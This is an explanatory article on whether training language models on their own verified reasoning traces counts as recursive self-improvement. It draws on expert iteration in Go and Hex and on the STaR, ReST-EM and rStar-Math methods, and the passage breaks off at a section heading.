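# Reasoning traces as training data for the next model: how far this is recursive self-improvement

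## The claim and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first to become widely known. Companies train these models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training also produces many written solutions that reached the right answer, and a laboratory can use them to train its next model. Some observers see this as an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next, and expect it to speed up progress.

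### The argument of January 2025

The best-known version of the claim comes from a forum comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who has long written about the scaling of neural networks. Willison (2025), a software developer who publicly logs AI news, quoted its central sentences on 16 January 2025. Gwern argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to "generate training data for the next model" rather than to serve customers. His example was o3, which OpenAI had announced the month before. When o1 reaches a right answer after a long and messy attempt, an engineer can cut the dead ends out of the transcript and train o3 on what remains, so that o3 reaches the answer more directly.

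This rests on an observation about search, which here means any extra computation a system uses when answering, such as trying many lines of attack and comparing them. Gwern credited Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, with the point that a network that searches well for even a short time can match one hundreds or thousands of times larger that does not search. If that is right, a laboratory with o1 and plenty of computers can already produce, at a high cost per answer, samples of what a much larger future model would write. Training on those samples gives the model's quick first response some of their quality, and the laboratory can then start searching again from a better position. It needs that better position because search alone levels off after an early jump in the score, and more search adds little until a smarter model directs it. Gwern had in mind the rating curves of DeepMind's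 Go programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which climbed in roughly this way.

He also concluded that a laboratory that believed all this would have little reason to release its best model. He was mildly surprised that OpenAI sold access to o1-pro instead of using the same computing power to train o3.

Gwern made this claim as an outsider trying to work out why OpenAI's staff sounded so confident, and he added that he did not think the company had built, or was about to build, artificial general intelligence. He thought that, until someone showed that skill gained on o1's kind of problem carried over to distant tasks, the method might follow the same course as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human ratings that made chatbots usable. It might produce a surprising one-time rise in benchmark scores and then leave progress at its old pace. In later replies he said that he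 expected a plateau. Most fields have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who has won. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can certify that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, put a more confident version to general readers a few weeks later. He suggested having o1 attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keeping only the correct solutions, and training the next model on them. That better model would solve harder problems, and its solutions would train the model after it. Todd thought such data was better than most text on the internet, because it contains the whole chain of reasoning and the result has been checked. He also thought there was room to scale up. He estimated that the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had cost about $1 million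 in computing, and that the leading American companies could afford a thousand times that. He answered the worry about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on unfiltered model output, by saying that the check removes the bad material.

That answer addresses whether the data is correct, but not whether the better model "can solve even harder problems", which the whole argument depends on. The model might instead only become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. One of Todd's readers, who works on climate prediction, raised a different difficulty, saying that researchers in that field don't get quick feedback on what works and disagree even about the framework for judging it. Todd agreed that whether progress on checkable problems transfers to other problems was a crucial open question.

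### Traces, verifiers and training

A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes out before giving an answer. A model asked for the sum of the first fifty odd numbers might write 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, note that these totals are squares, and conclude that the sum is 50² = 2,500.

The verifier is whatever decides whether to keep a solution. For the sum above, it can be a program that compares the last line with an answer key, 2,500. For computer code it is usually a suite of tests, for a formal proof it is a proof checker, and for an essay it may have to be another model. The trace above guessed a pattern from three cases and proved nothing, yet it passes the answer-key check, whereas a proof checker would accept only a complete proof. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves "verifier" for checks that carry a guarantee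 of soundness and calls the others judges. It also finds that self-improvement has been strongest where the check was most reliable. Calling judges verifiers too, as the definition above does, is convenient but can hide the difference between checks that carry this guarantee and checks that don't.

A laboratory can use the verdicts in two ways. In rejection sampling, it draws many solutions to each problem, discards those the verifier rejects, and trains the model to imitate the rest, much as it would train on text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the verdict serves as a reward, and the training algorithm updates the model after each batch of attempts instead of after one large collection. Each update makes the choices found in successful traces more probable and those found in failed traces less probable, and the slightly altered model then tries again.

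The trace loop is the cycle of sampling solutions from a model, keeping the good ones, training a model on them, and repeating. One pass through the loop is a round, and the model it produces is the successor, whether the laboratory built it from scratch or updated the old one.

Distillation, which is easy to confuse with this, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A small model can gain a great deal from it, but the ability comes from the teacher. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, points out that if there is a stronger teacher anywhere in the chain, we cannot tell whether the loop itself produced a gain. Gwern described an odd intermediate case, in which the teacher is the same model with more time to think. The extra time puts the teacher ahead of its pupil at first. The pupil then becomes the next teacher,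 and it is not obvious that extra thinking time will give as large a lead in later rounds.

### One round on ten problems

Researchers usually describe what a model can do with repeated tries by pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

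1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the probability of at least one success is 34% in eight attempts and 96% in 64. The expected pass@k for a set of problems is the average, over the set, of the probability of at least one success in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary score.

Now take an invented set of ten problems and a model that makes ten attempts at each, one hundred traces in all.

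| Problems | Success rate per attempt | Correct traces expected per problem | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 4 and 5 | 50% | 5 | 99.9% |
| 6 and 7 | 10% | 1 | 65% |
| 8 and 9 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The model's pass@1 is 39% and its pass@10 is 65%. On average the verifier keeps 39 of the hundred traces, and 27 of those come from problems 1 to 3, which the model needed little training on. Problems 4 and 5 supply ten more, and problems 6 and 7 together supply about two. There is an 82% chance that problems 8 and 9 both supply none, and problem 10 cannot supply any.

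So the model produces the most correct traces on the problems where it has least to learn. An engineer can correct for this by capping the number of traces per easy problem and making more attempts at the hard ones. A correct trace takes about 1.1 attempts on problem 1 and 100 on problem 8. On problem 10, no number of attempts is enough. The successor can improve there only if something it learned elsewhere, such as a lemma or a habit of checking its work, carries over.

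A weak verifier would let worthless traces into the training set. If problem 10 were a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random would answer correctly in about a quarter of its attempts, so two or three such traces would pass.

In practice, a round of training can fail to improve a model even when the check on its traces is strict. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes one round with two language models on Python programming tasks. The filter kept only solutions that had passed their tests, which left 76 of 80 from a Qwen model and 66 of 80 from a weaker Llama model. After each model trained on its own solutions, the Qwen model's first-attempt score on held-out problems rose from 80% to 85%, while the Llama model's fell from 57% to 50%. The paper attributes the drop to the weaker model's smaller and noisier training set, saying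 that tuning on it disrupted more than it taught. Differences of five and seven points on one benchmark could be partly noise, but they are a reason not to assume that correct traces always make a better successor.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) begins its survey with the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", had in mind an AI that understands its own design and modifies it. In a trace loop, the model writes solutions to problems and engineers run a training algorithm on them, so the model doesn't modify itself or need to understand its own design.

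People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely and with more confusion. In a July research note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguished three uses of the term. In all three, a model's capabilities feed back into improving models.

In the weakest use of the term, which the note attributes to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, any feedback from AI into its own development counts as recursive self-improvement. A loop that trains on reasoning traces then qualifies from its first useful round, but so do many other things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the note accompanies, remarks that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development, and that AI has done so for a long time. In this sense, the claim about reasoning traces is true but not very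 informative.

A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, so steady doubling does not qualify. METR cites Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, as its example of someone who uses the term this way. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he sets three conditions: the loop is closed, so that models go on producing better models; each model yields a bigger improvement than the last; and no friction builds up to slow the process. He expects friction, which is why he calls the process "lossy". Researchers can test whether a trace loop meets the second condition by measuring the improvement in each round.

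The third use of "recursive self-improvement" requires full autonomy. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply the term to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and they write, "We are not there yet". A trace loop alone falls well short of this because people choose the problems, build the verifier, decide the size of the successor and pay for the computers. Cunningham records that Clark has also used a milder version, "prosaic" self-improvement, to mean a compounding speedup in the productivity of the laboratories.

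Chen and colleagues instead classify systems by whether the standard of success stays fixed. They use "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed outside check, and "open-ended recursive self-improvement" only for a system that also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. By this test, a loop that relies on an answer key is bounded, however many rounds it goes through.

Instead of using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, METR asks about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The restriction on inputs is useful here. If a laboratory trains a successor on its predecessor's traces and also gives it ten times the computing power, it can't infer much about what the traces contributed from an improvement between the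 two.

### Amplification and compounding

To test whether a loop is self-reinforcing, Strozzi takes a baseline from the base model, the model before the loop began. Its pass@k at a very large k measures its frontier, or how many problems it could already solve given enough tries. In the toy set the frontier is nine problems out of ten, because in 1,000 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve everything except problem 10.

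Amplification is training that makes a model reliably do what its base model could already do sometimes, given many attempts. The score rises from round to round, but the gains do not grow, and the model stays within the limits of what the base model could do with many attempts. Compounding means that the gains grow from round to round, or that the successor solves problems the base model could not solve even in very many attempts.

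Suppose one round lifts the five success rates in the table to 95%, 80%, 40%, 3% and 0%, and a second lifts them to 97%, 90%, 60%, 10% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 39% to 53% and then to 61%. The gains are 14 points and then 8, so the gain ratio (the improvement in one round divided by the improvement in the previous round) is a little under 0.6. Problem 10 remains unsolved, and the result counts as amplification under either test.

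The two tests for compounding can disagree, though. If the success rate on a single problem goes from 1% to 10% to 50%, the gains are 9 and then 40 points, a ratio above 4, yet the base model could already have solved the problem with a few hundred tries. Growing gains over two or three rounds are therefore weak evidence of anything lasting. Conversely, a successor might solve problem 10 and then make no further progress. Also, "could not solve" always means "did not solve within the budget". A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will still record no successes in about 37% of runs of 1,000 attempts.

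Amplification still has value because errors compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to correct itself, completes a twenty-step task 36% of the time; at 99% per step, it completes 82%. Training that only made models more dependable could still turn an assistant that needs constant watching into one that does a day's engineering, and that engineering might go into the next model.

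### Why takeoff speed comes into it

Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. People usually argue about how long it would take. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Many have since adopted this test.

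A shortage of data could hold back recursive self-improvement. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text, especially good text, is limited. Cunningham and colleagues list high-quality data among the inputs that might run short and weaken the feedback loop in which better AI helps build better AI, though they also cite arguments that most algorithmic progress makes the data go further and so prevents the shortage. A model that learns from its own checked work depends less on human text. More computing power then produces more traces, and a better model produces traces that solve harder problems. Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, which Todd stressed are also close to the skills that AI research requires.

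The loop still needs problems and a way to check solutions. One of Gwern's critics argued that if human experts write the questions and supply the answers, training cannot go far beyond what experts can answer, however much computing power is added. This objection is strongest when the verifier is an answer key, and weaker when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. For example, we can confirm that a model has factored a large number by multiplying the factors, without knowing them in advance.

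## Expert iteration in Go and Hex

The loop Gwern described for language models had already been used in board games, where it is called expert iteration and took programs from random moves to play well beyond the best humans. A search finds better moves than a neural network picks on its own, and the network then trains to pick those moves without the search. Two groups developed the method independently. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides wins. DeepMind applied it to Go in its program AlphaGo Zero.

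### One round of expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. The apprentice assigns a probability to each legal move in a position without looking ahead. The expert is a Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of possible continuations, returns more often to moves that have turned out well, and chooses the move it has tried most. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert searches from each position, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then steers the search towards promising moves. This makes the expert stronger, so the next apprentice learns from better moves.

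In Hex, using the trained apprentice to guide the search made the search much stronger. The first expert was a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move. An apprentice network trained on its choices played about as well without any lookahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the researchers used this network to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

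According to Anthony and colleagues, a round can improve the apprentice by at most the expert's lead over it, and the accuracy of the imitation decides how much of that gain the new apprentice gets. So a loop can stall because the search no longer finds better moves, or because the network cannot learn them. Neither had happened by the end of the Hex experiments. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts that used it, and the training curves had not levelled off. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, and 59% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.

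### The training target and the loss

AlphaGo Zero's network, with weights θ, takes a position s and outputs (p, v) = f_θ(s). The vector p holds a probability for each move, and the number v is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Each simulation in the search moves down the tree by picking the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average of the forecasts made so far for positions below that move. U is a bonus proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is its number of visits. The network's probability therefore counts heavily at first and less as visits accumulate, so the search can come to favor a move the network rated lower.

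After 1,600 simulations the search has its own probabilities, π, with π_a proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ). When the "temperature" τ is 1, π_a is just the share of visits that went to move a. The game continues until the rules decide it or one side resigns, and the result z is +1 if the player to move at s went on to win and −1 otherwise. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, adjust θ to reduce

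l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The sum, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The last term penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising its games, and the constant c sets the strength of that penalty.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search gives them 20%, 75% and 5% of its visits. The cross-entropy is 1.12 (in natural logarithms), and training can lower it to 0.69 by moving p towards π. If the network also predicts v = 0.1 and the player loses, the squared term adds 1.21.

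Anthony and colleagues trained one Hex network on the search's visit shares, using the same cross-entropy, and another on only the move the search chose. The two networks predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

Reasoning traces usually carry much less information than this. Rejection sampling grades each solution only as a whole and discards the failures. AlphaGo Zero also learned from lost games, because a loss corrects v and the search provides a target for every move, often a better move than the network's first choice.

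### How far AlphaGo Zero climbed

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. DeepMind generated the games in roughly 200 rounds of 25,000. A new network was used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after 36 hours, and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

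A second run also started from random play, with a network twice as deep. It lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the resulting program in a tournament at five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days), with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
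| AlphaGo Zero (40 days), network alone | 3,055 |

After 40 days of training, the network without any lookahead played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which had searched on 176 graphics processors. Search added another 2,130 Elo points, so the network still had better moves to imitate. The limit was more likely how much a network of that size could learn from the search.

Improvement slows somewhere after the third day. The World Economic Forum (2017) puts the first run at more than 4,000 points after three days, so the second run, with six times as many games and a deeper network, finished less than 1,200 points higher. The comparison is rough because these were separate runs. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round's improvement as small, even while the program was overtaking its predecessors.

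*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the plateau more directly, on a smaller 9×9 Go board. With 16 simulations per move, the win rate in test games at six successively larger training budgets was 57%, 80%, 83%, 88%, 89% and 89%. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, which accounts for some of the slowing.

DeepMind soon generalised the method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used the same loss, dropped the 55% test and updated one network continuously. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), in under two. In Go it beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game,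 starting from random weights. The same algorithm worked for all three games, but nobody had shown that skill at one transferred to another. The case therefore doesn't help answer Todd's open question about whether reasoning models' progress on checkable problems transfers to other problems.

### Training compute in place of search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how these gains depend on computing power. Hex suited this because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. The snapshots played one another, and the best also played a version of MoHex that plays perfectly on these boards, so a rating of zero means perfect play.

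In each training run, the network's rating climbed and then levelled off. The best rating at each level of compute rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until play was perfect. Jones had wondered whether the curves would show spikes, which might mark some key insight, and found none. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that Neumann and Gros saw similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

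If every round used the same amount of compute and the program stayed on this slope, the second round would add about 150 points, the third 88, the fourth 62 and the tenth 23. The gain ratio would stay below one, so expert iteration fails one test for compounding. It easily passes the other, because a player choosing random moves would not beat AlphaGo Lee in any feasible number of attempts.

Jones also varied the amount of search at play time. For a given snapshot, more search raised the rating only up to a point. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times the training compute could be just as strong with about one-fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a player that searches 64 positions per move could play equally well without search if it had about 34 times the training compute.

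Gwern relies on these results to argue that search levels off unless a better network directs it, and that before it levels off, it can produce training data as good as a stronger network's. Jones measured the exchange rate of fifteen to ten in Hex, however, and the experiments don't show what it would be for a language model writing a proof. The point where search stops helping varies even among board games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that AlphaZero gained about 1,040 points in Go when its search grew from 800 steps per move to 16,000.

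### What kept the loop running

Go and Hex have an exact verifier that needs almost no computation, a short program that applies the rules to the final position to determine the winner. Some of AlphaGo Zero's games were still recorded with the wrong winner, because it resigned games that looked clearly lost to save computing time. DeepMind set the resignation threshold so that AlphaGo Zero could still have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned, and checked this by playing a tenth of all games to the end. AlphaGo Zero also had perfect knowledge of the rules during its search, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move.

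Self-play also gives the program an opponent of similar strength throughout training, so both sides win often enough for the results to be informative. A fixed set of problems becomes too easy as the model improves. However, a program trained by self-play meets only the kinds of play it produces itself, so it can miss weaknesses that other opponents could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that opponents built to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, could beat it.

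Finally, search has to beat the unaided network reliably, or the network has nothing to learn from it. In the 9×9 Go experiments in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, runs with only two simulations per move reached a win rate of 18% at the second budget and stayed within a percentage point of that through four larger budgets. Two simulations probably improve too little on the network's first guess to teach it much. More search per move does not always give better results for the same budget. With 64 simulations, the win rate was only 72% at the largest budget, though it was still rising.

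### Mathematics, programming and open-ended work

Mathematics comes closest to Go in how exactly results can be checked. A proof checker is as exact as the rules of Go, though it needs proofs in a formal language, and an answer key is easier to use but less exact. Mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the model, so somebody has to keep supplying problems just beyond the model's reach, and some researchers now have models set the problems themselves. Search is also harder. A Go position has at most 362 legal moves, counting the pass, while the next line of a written argument could be almost anything, and no rule scores a half-finished proof. Researchers have adapted tree search to mathematics by training models to estimate progress, but those estimates can be wrong. If a model instead just makes many attempts and all of them fail, there is nothing to imitate, whereas a search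 in Go always ends with a preferred move.

In programming, the verifier takes little compute but is inexact. Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass, and a loop that trains against the same tests for many rounds has many chances to produce one that does. Programming also usually lacks an opponent. One exception is making a correct program faster, where the model tries to beat the previous best time, which improves as the model does. Search works better than in mathematics when the tests are available while the model is working, because running a half-built program gives some idea of what to fix. That advantage shrinks on large projects, where a full run of the tests can take hours and gives little indication of whether the code will be easy to maintain.

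Open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction or writing a policy, has no verifier of this kind, which also weakens the other two conditions. Two models can compete to write the better research plan, but without a verifier the contest does not show which one improved. Longer thinking may produce a better plan, and a laboratory can ask another model to judge it, but the laboratory then has trouble telling a better plan from one that merely suits the judge. Real-world results can settle some of these questions, but slowly. If a research plan takes six months to succeed or fail, the 200 rounds that AlphaGo Zero went through in three days would take a century.

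## Language models trained on their own correct solutions: STaR, ReST-EM and rStar-Math

The early trace loops for language models used an answer key as the verifier and did not use the tree search that drives expert iteration. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which they believed was the first method to let a pre-trained language model improve itself in this way over repeated rounds. STaR needed about ten explanations written by people, plus a large set of problems with known answers, while some earlier attempts to teach models to reason in steps had needed thousands of such explanations.

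### One round of STaR

The model was GPT-J, a public language model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps.

1. GPT-J reads a few problems with worked reasoning, then a new problem, and writes its own reasoning and an answer. It makes one attempt at each problem.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose answers match the key.
3. For each problem GPT-J got wrong, the researchers show it the problem again with the correct answer marked, and it writes reasoning that leads there. They keep this trace too if it ends on the marked answer, but they delete the hint, so the training data looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
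4. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they kept. The resulting model makes the attempts in the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues added a hint that marks the correct answer when the model gets a problem wrong. Without it, the model learns nothing from the problems it fails, and stops improving once it solves no new ones. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices include your mouth, a grocery cart and a fruit basket. If GPT-J chooses wrongly, the hint marks the grocery cart, and the model only has to explain why groceries would be there.

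STaR went back to the original GPT-J in every round to avoid overfitting, which means learning the training problems too closely to do well on others. This also makes it a fairly clean test of whether traces can carry progress from one model to the next, because each model inherits no weights from the one before. The test is not perfectly clean, since STaR also lengthened the training by 20% each round.

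### A policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1

Training on correct solutions looks like plain imitation, but it is close to the basic method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient. Suppose a model with weights θ writes reasoning r and answer a to problem x with probability p_θ(r, a | x). It gets a reward of 1 if a matches the correct answer y and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then just its chance of answering correctly:

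J(θ) = Σ p_θ(r, a | x) · 1[a = y]

The sum runs over everything the model could write, and 1[a = y] equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To raise J, we need to know how it changes with the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(r, a | x) · 1[a = y] · ∇log p_θ(r, a | x)

Each term is weighted by p_θ, so the sum is an average over the model's own attempts, and we can estimate it by sampling. A wrong attempt contributes zero, while a correct one contributes ∇log p_θ, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters to imitate a text. Fine-tuning on only the correct attempts therefore amounts to a policy-gradient step.

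STaR only approximates this. GPT-J always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling at random, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias it. The researchers also took many training steps on each batch of traces, although the formula is exact only for the weights that produced them. Traces written with a hint depart further from the formula, because the model was given the answer before writing them.

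The formula also explains why the loop gets stuck. If every attempt at a problem fails, every term for that problem is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Nor does the model learn directly from the mistakes in failed attempts, which become less probable only as successful traces become more probable. Many later algorithms subtract the average reward, so that a failed attempt counts against the steps in it.

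### What GPT-J gained

In the simplest test, GPT-J added two whole numbers of up to five digits and wrote out the carrying. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all the sums right. A GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model did badly at sums of one length until it had mostly mastered sums one digit shorter. In another run, the researchers added longer sums from about the twentieth round. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums that long.

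The other two tests used questions in ordinary English. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice set with five options per question, and GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculations.

| GPT-J, by method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
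| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, a model trained with STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger that was trained on the answers alone. The GPT-3 version scored 73.0%, while people score 89%.

On GSM8K, the loop tripled GPT-J's score after 36 rounds without hints, but the model still failed about nine problems in ten. It had found correct solutions to only a quarter of the training problems. Another ten rounds with hints added little, and traces written with a hint covered just 0.5% of the training set. GPT-J was apparently too weak to explain most of the answers it was given. The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. It could not begin to improve GPT-2, which is older and smaller, even on addition.

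### ReST-EM and larger models

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried the loop on Google's PaLM 2 models, which were much more capable than GPT-J. Their version, ReST-EM, is named after a statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation and alternates between two steps.

In the Generate step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory coding problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers check the mathematics against an answer key and the programs with tests, then keep at most ten correct solutions per problem. In the Improve step, they fine-tune the base model on these solutions. They use no hints and, like Zelikman and colleagues, start again from the base model every round. When they instead kept training the latest model, it did about as well on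 APPS but clearly worse on HumanEval, a separate set of coding problems.

The link with expectation-maximisation comes with a guarantee. Write s for a whole solution and r(x, s) for its reward of 0 or 1. The Generate step draws from

q(s | x) ∝ r(x, s) · p_θ(s | x)

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. The Improve step then adjusts θ to make solutions drawn from q as probable as possible. In the ideal version of the algorithm, alternating these steps never lowers a certain lower bound on the log-probability of a correct solution. But this applies to the problems in the training set. In practice, the models' scores on the training problems rose steadily with each round while their scores on new problems did not.

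The coding models made most of their gains in the first round and got worse on both APPS and HumanEval in the second. In mathematics, gains continued after the first round but were small. The largest model, PaLM 2-L, scored 41.0% on new MATH problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which would affect coding more because APPS has only about a third as many problems as MATH.

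They also tested whether several rounds of training work better than one large round. PaLM 2-L wrote three times the usual number of solutions, and a single round of training on them gave 40.3%, 1.6 points less than three ordinary rounds. This suggests that the improved models wrote more useful traces than the base model. A self-reinforcing loop depends on this effect, which was small here and may be partly noise. In a related test, the model scored slightly lower with 4,000 problems than with 2,000, and repeating the runs to measure the variation would have cost too much.

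### Model-written and human-written solutions

PaLM 2 models learned more from their own solutions than from solutions written by people, partly because MATH provides one human solution per problem and the model can generate ten. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and compared training on one human solution per problem with training on one model solution per problem. The model's solutions still gave better results.

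"Beyond Human Data", the ReST-EM paper, suggested that a model's own solutions are closer than human ones to what it would write anyway. If so, they may work better as training data because the model can imitate them more easily, not necessarily because the mathematics is better. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the smaller PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human ones. PaLM 2-S did even better with PaLM 2-L's solutions than with its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

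After ReST-EM training on competition mathematics, PaLM 2-L improved on GSM8K, and on a Hungarian school-leaving exam it beat every model in the comparison except GPT-4. Singh and colleagues found no major decline on a varied set of other reasoning tasks. But competition and school mathematics are closely related, so transfer between them does little to answer Todd's question of whether such gains extend to fields without an answer key. ReST-EM raised scores most on problems that the base model already solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. A separate test is needed to determine whether such a loop adds any new ability.

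### rStar-Math puts the search back

ReST-EM replaced the tree search of expert iteration with plain repeated sampling, and Singh and colleagues suggested trying search next. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft used search in *rStar-Math*, which appeared the same month as Gwern's comment.

rStar-Math uses two small models. One proposes steps towards a solution, and the other, the process preference model, scores them. These scores guide the search towards promising partial solutions, as AlphaGo Zero's forecast of the winner does in Go. It's hard to put an exact number on how good a single step is, so Guan and colleagues trained the scorer to learn which steps are better than others. The first model writes code alongside its reasoning so that a computer can check each step. After each round of search, both models train on the results, and the improved models run the next search.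 Over four rounds, the system produced millions of solutions to 747,000 problems.

rStar-Math raised the MATH score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 58.8% to 90.0%, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the model solved an average of 8 out of 15 problems. The 90.0% score used search, so the 31-point rise reflects both four rounds of training and the extra computation spent on each answer. Dividing the rise by four would therefore not give the gain from each round.

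The first round also relied on a much larger model from DeepSeek to write the solutions, and Qwen took over from the second round. The first round was therefore distillation, and some of what the small model learned from it probably persisted into the later rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Guan and colleagues that the system works "without distillation from superior models", unless they meant only models such as o1. Because of this teacher, rStar-Math's total is weak evidence of self-improvement by Strozzi's standard.

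The best result for a smaller model has the same problem. Guan and colleagues report that Phi3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 41.4% to 86.4% on MATH. But computing power was limited, so only Qwen went through the four rounds. Phi3-mini trained on solutions from Qwen's fourth round and used Qwen's final scorer in its search. Its 45-point rise shows how much a small model can gain from a good teacher and a good search, rather than from repeated training on its own solutions.

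### Right answers from wrong reasoning

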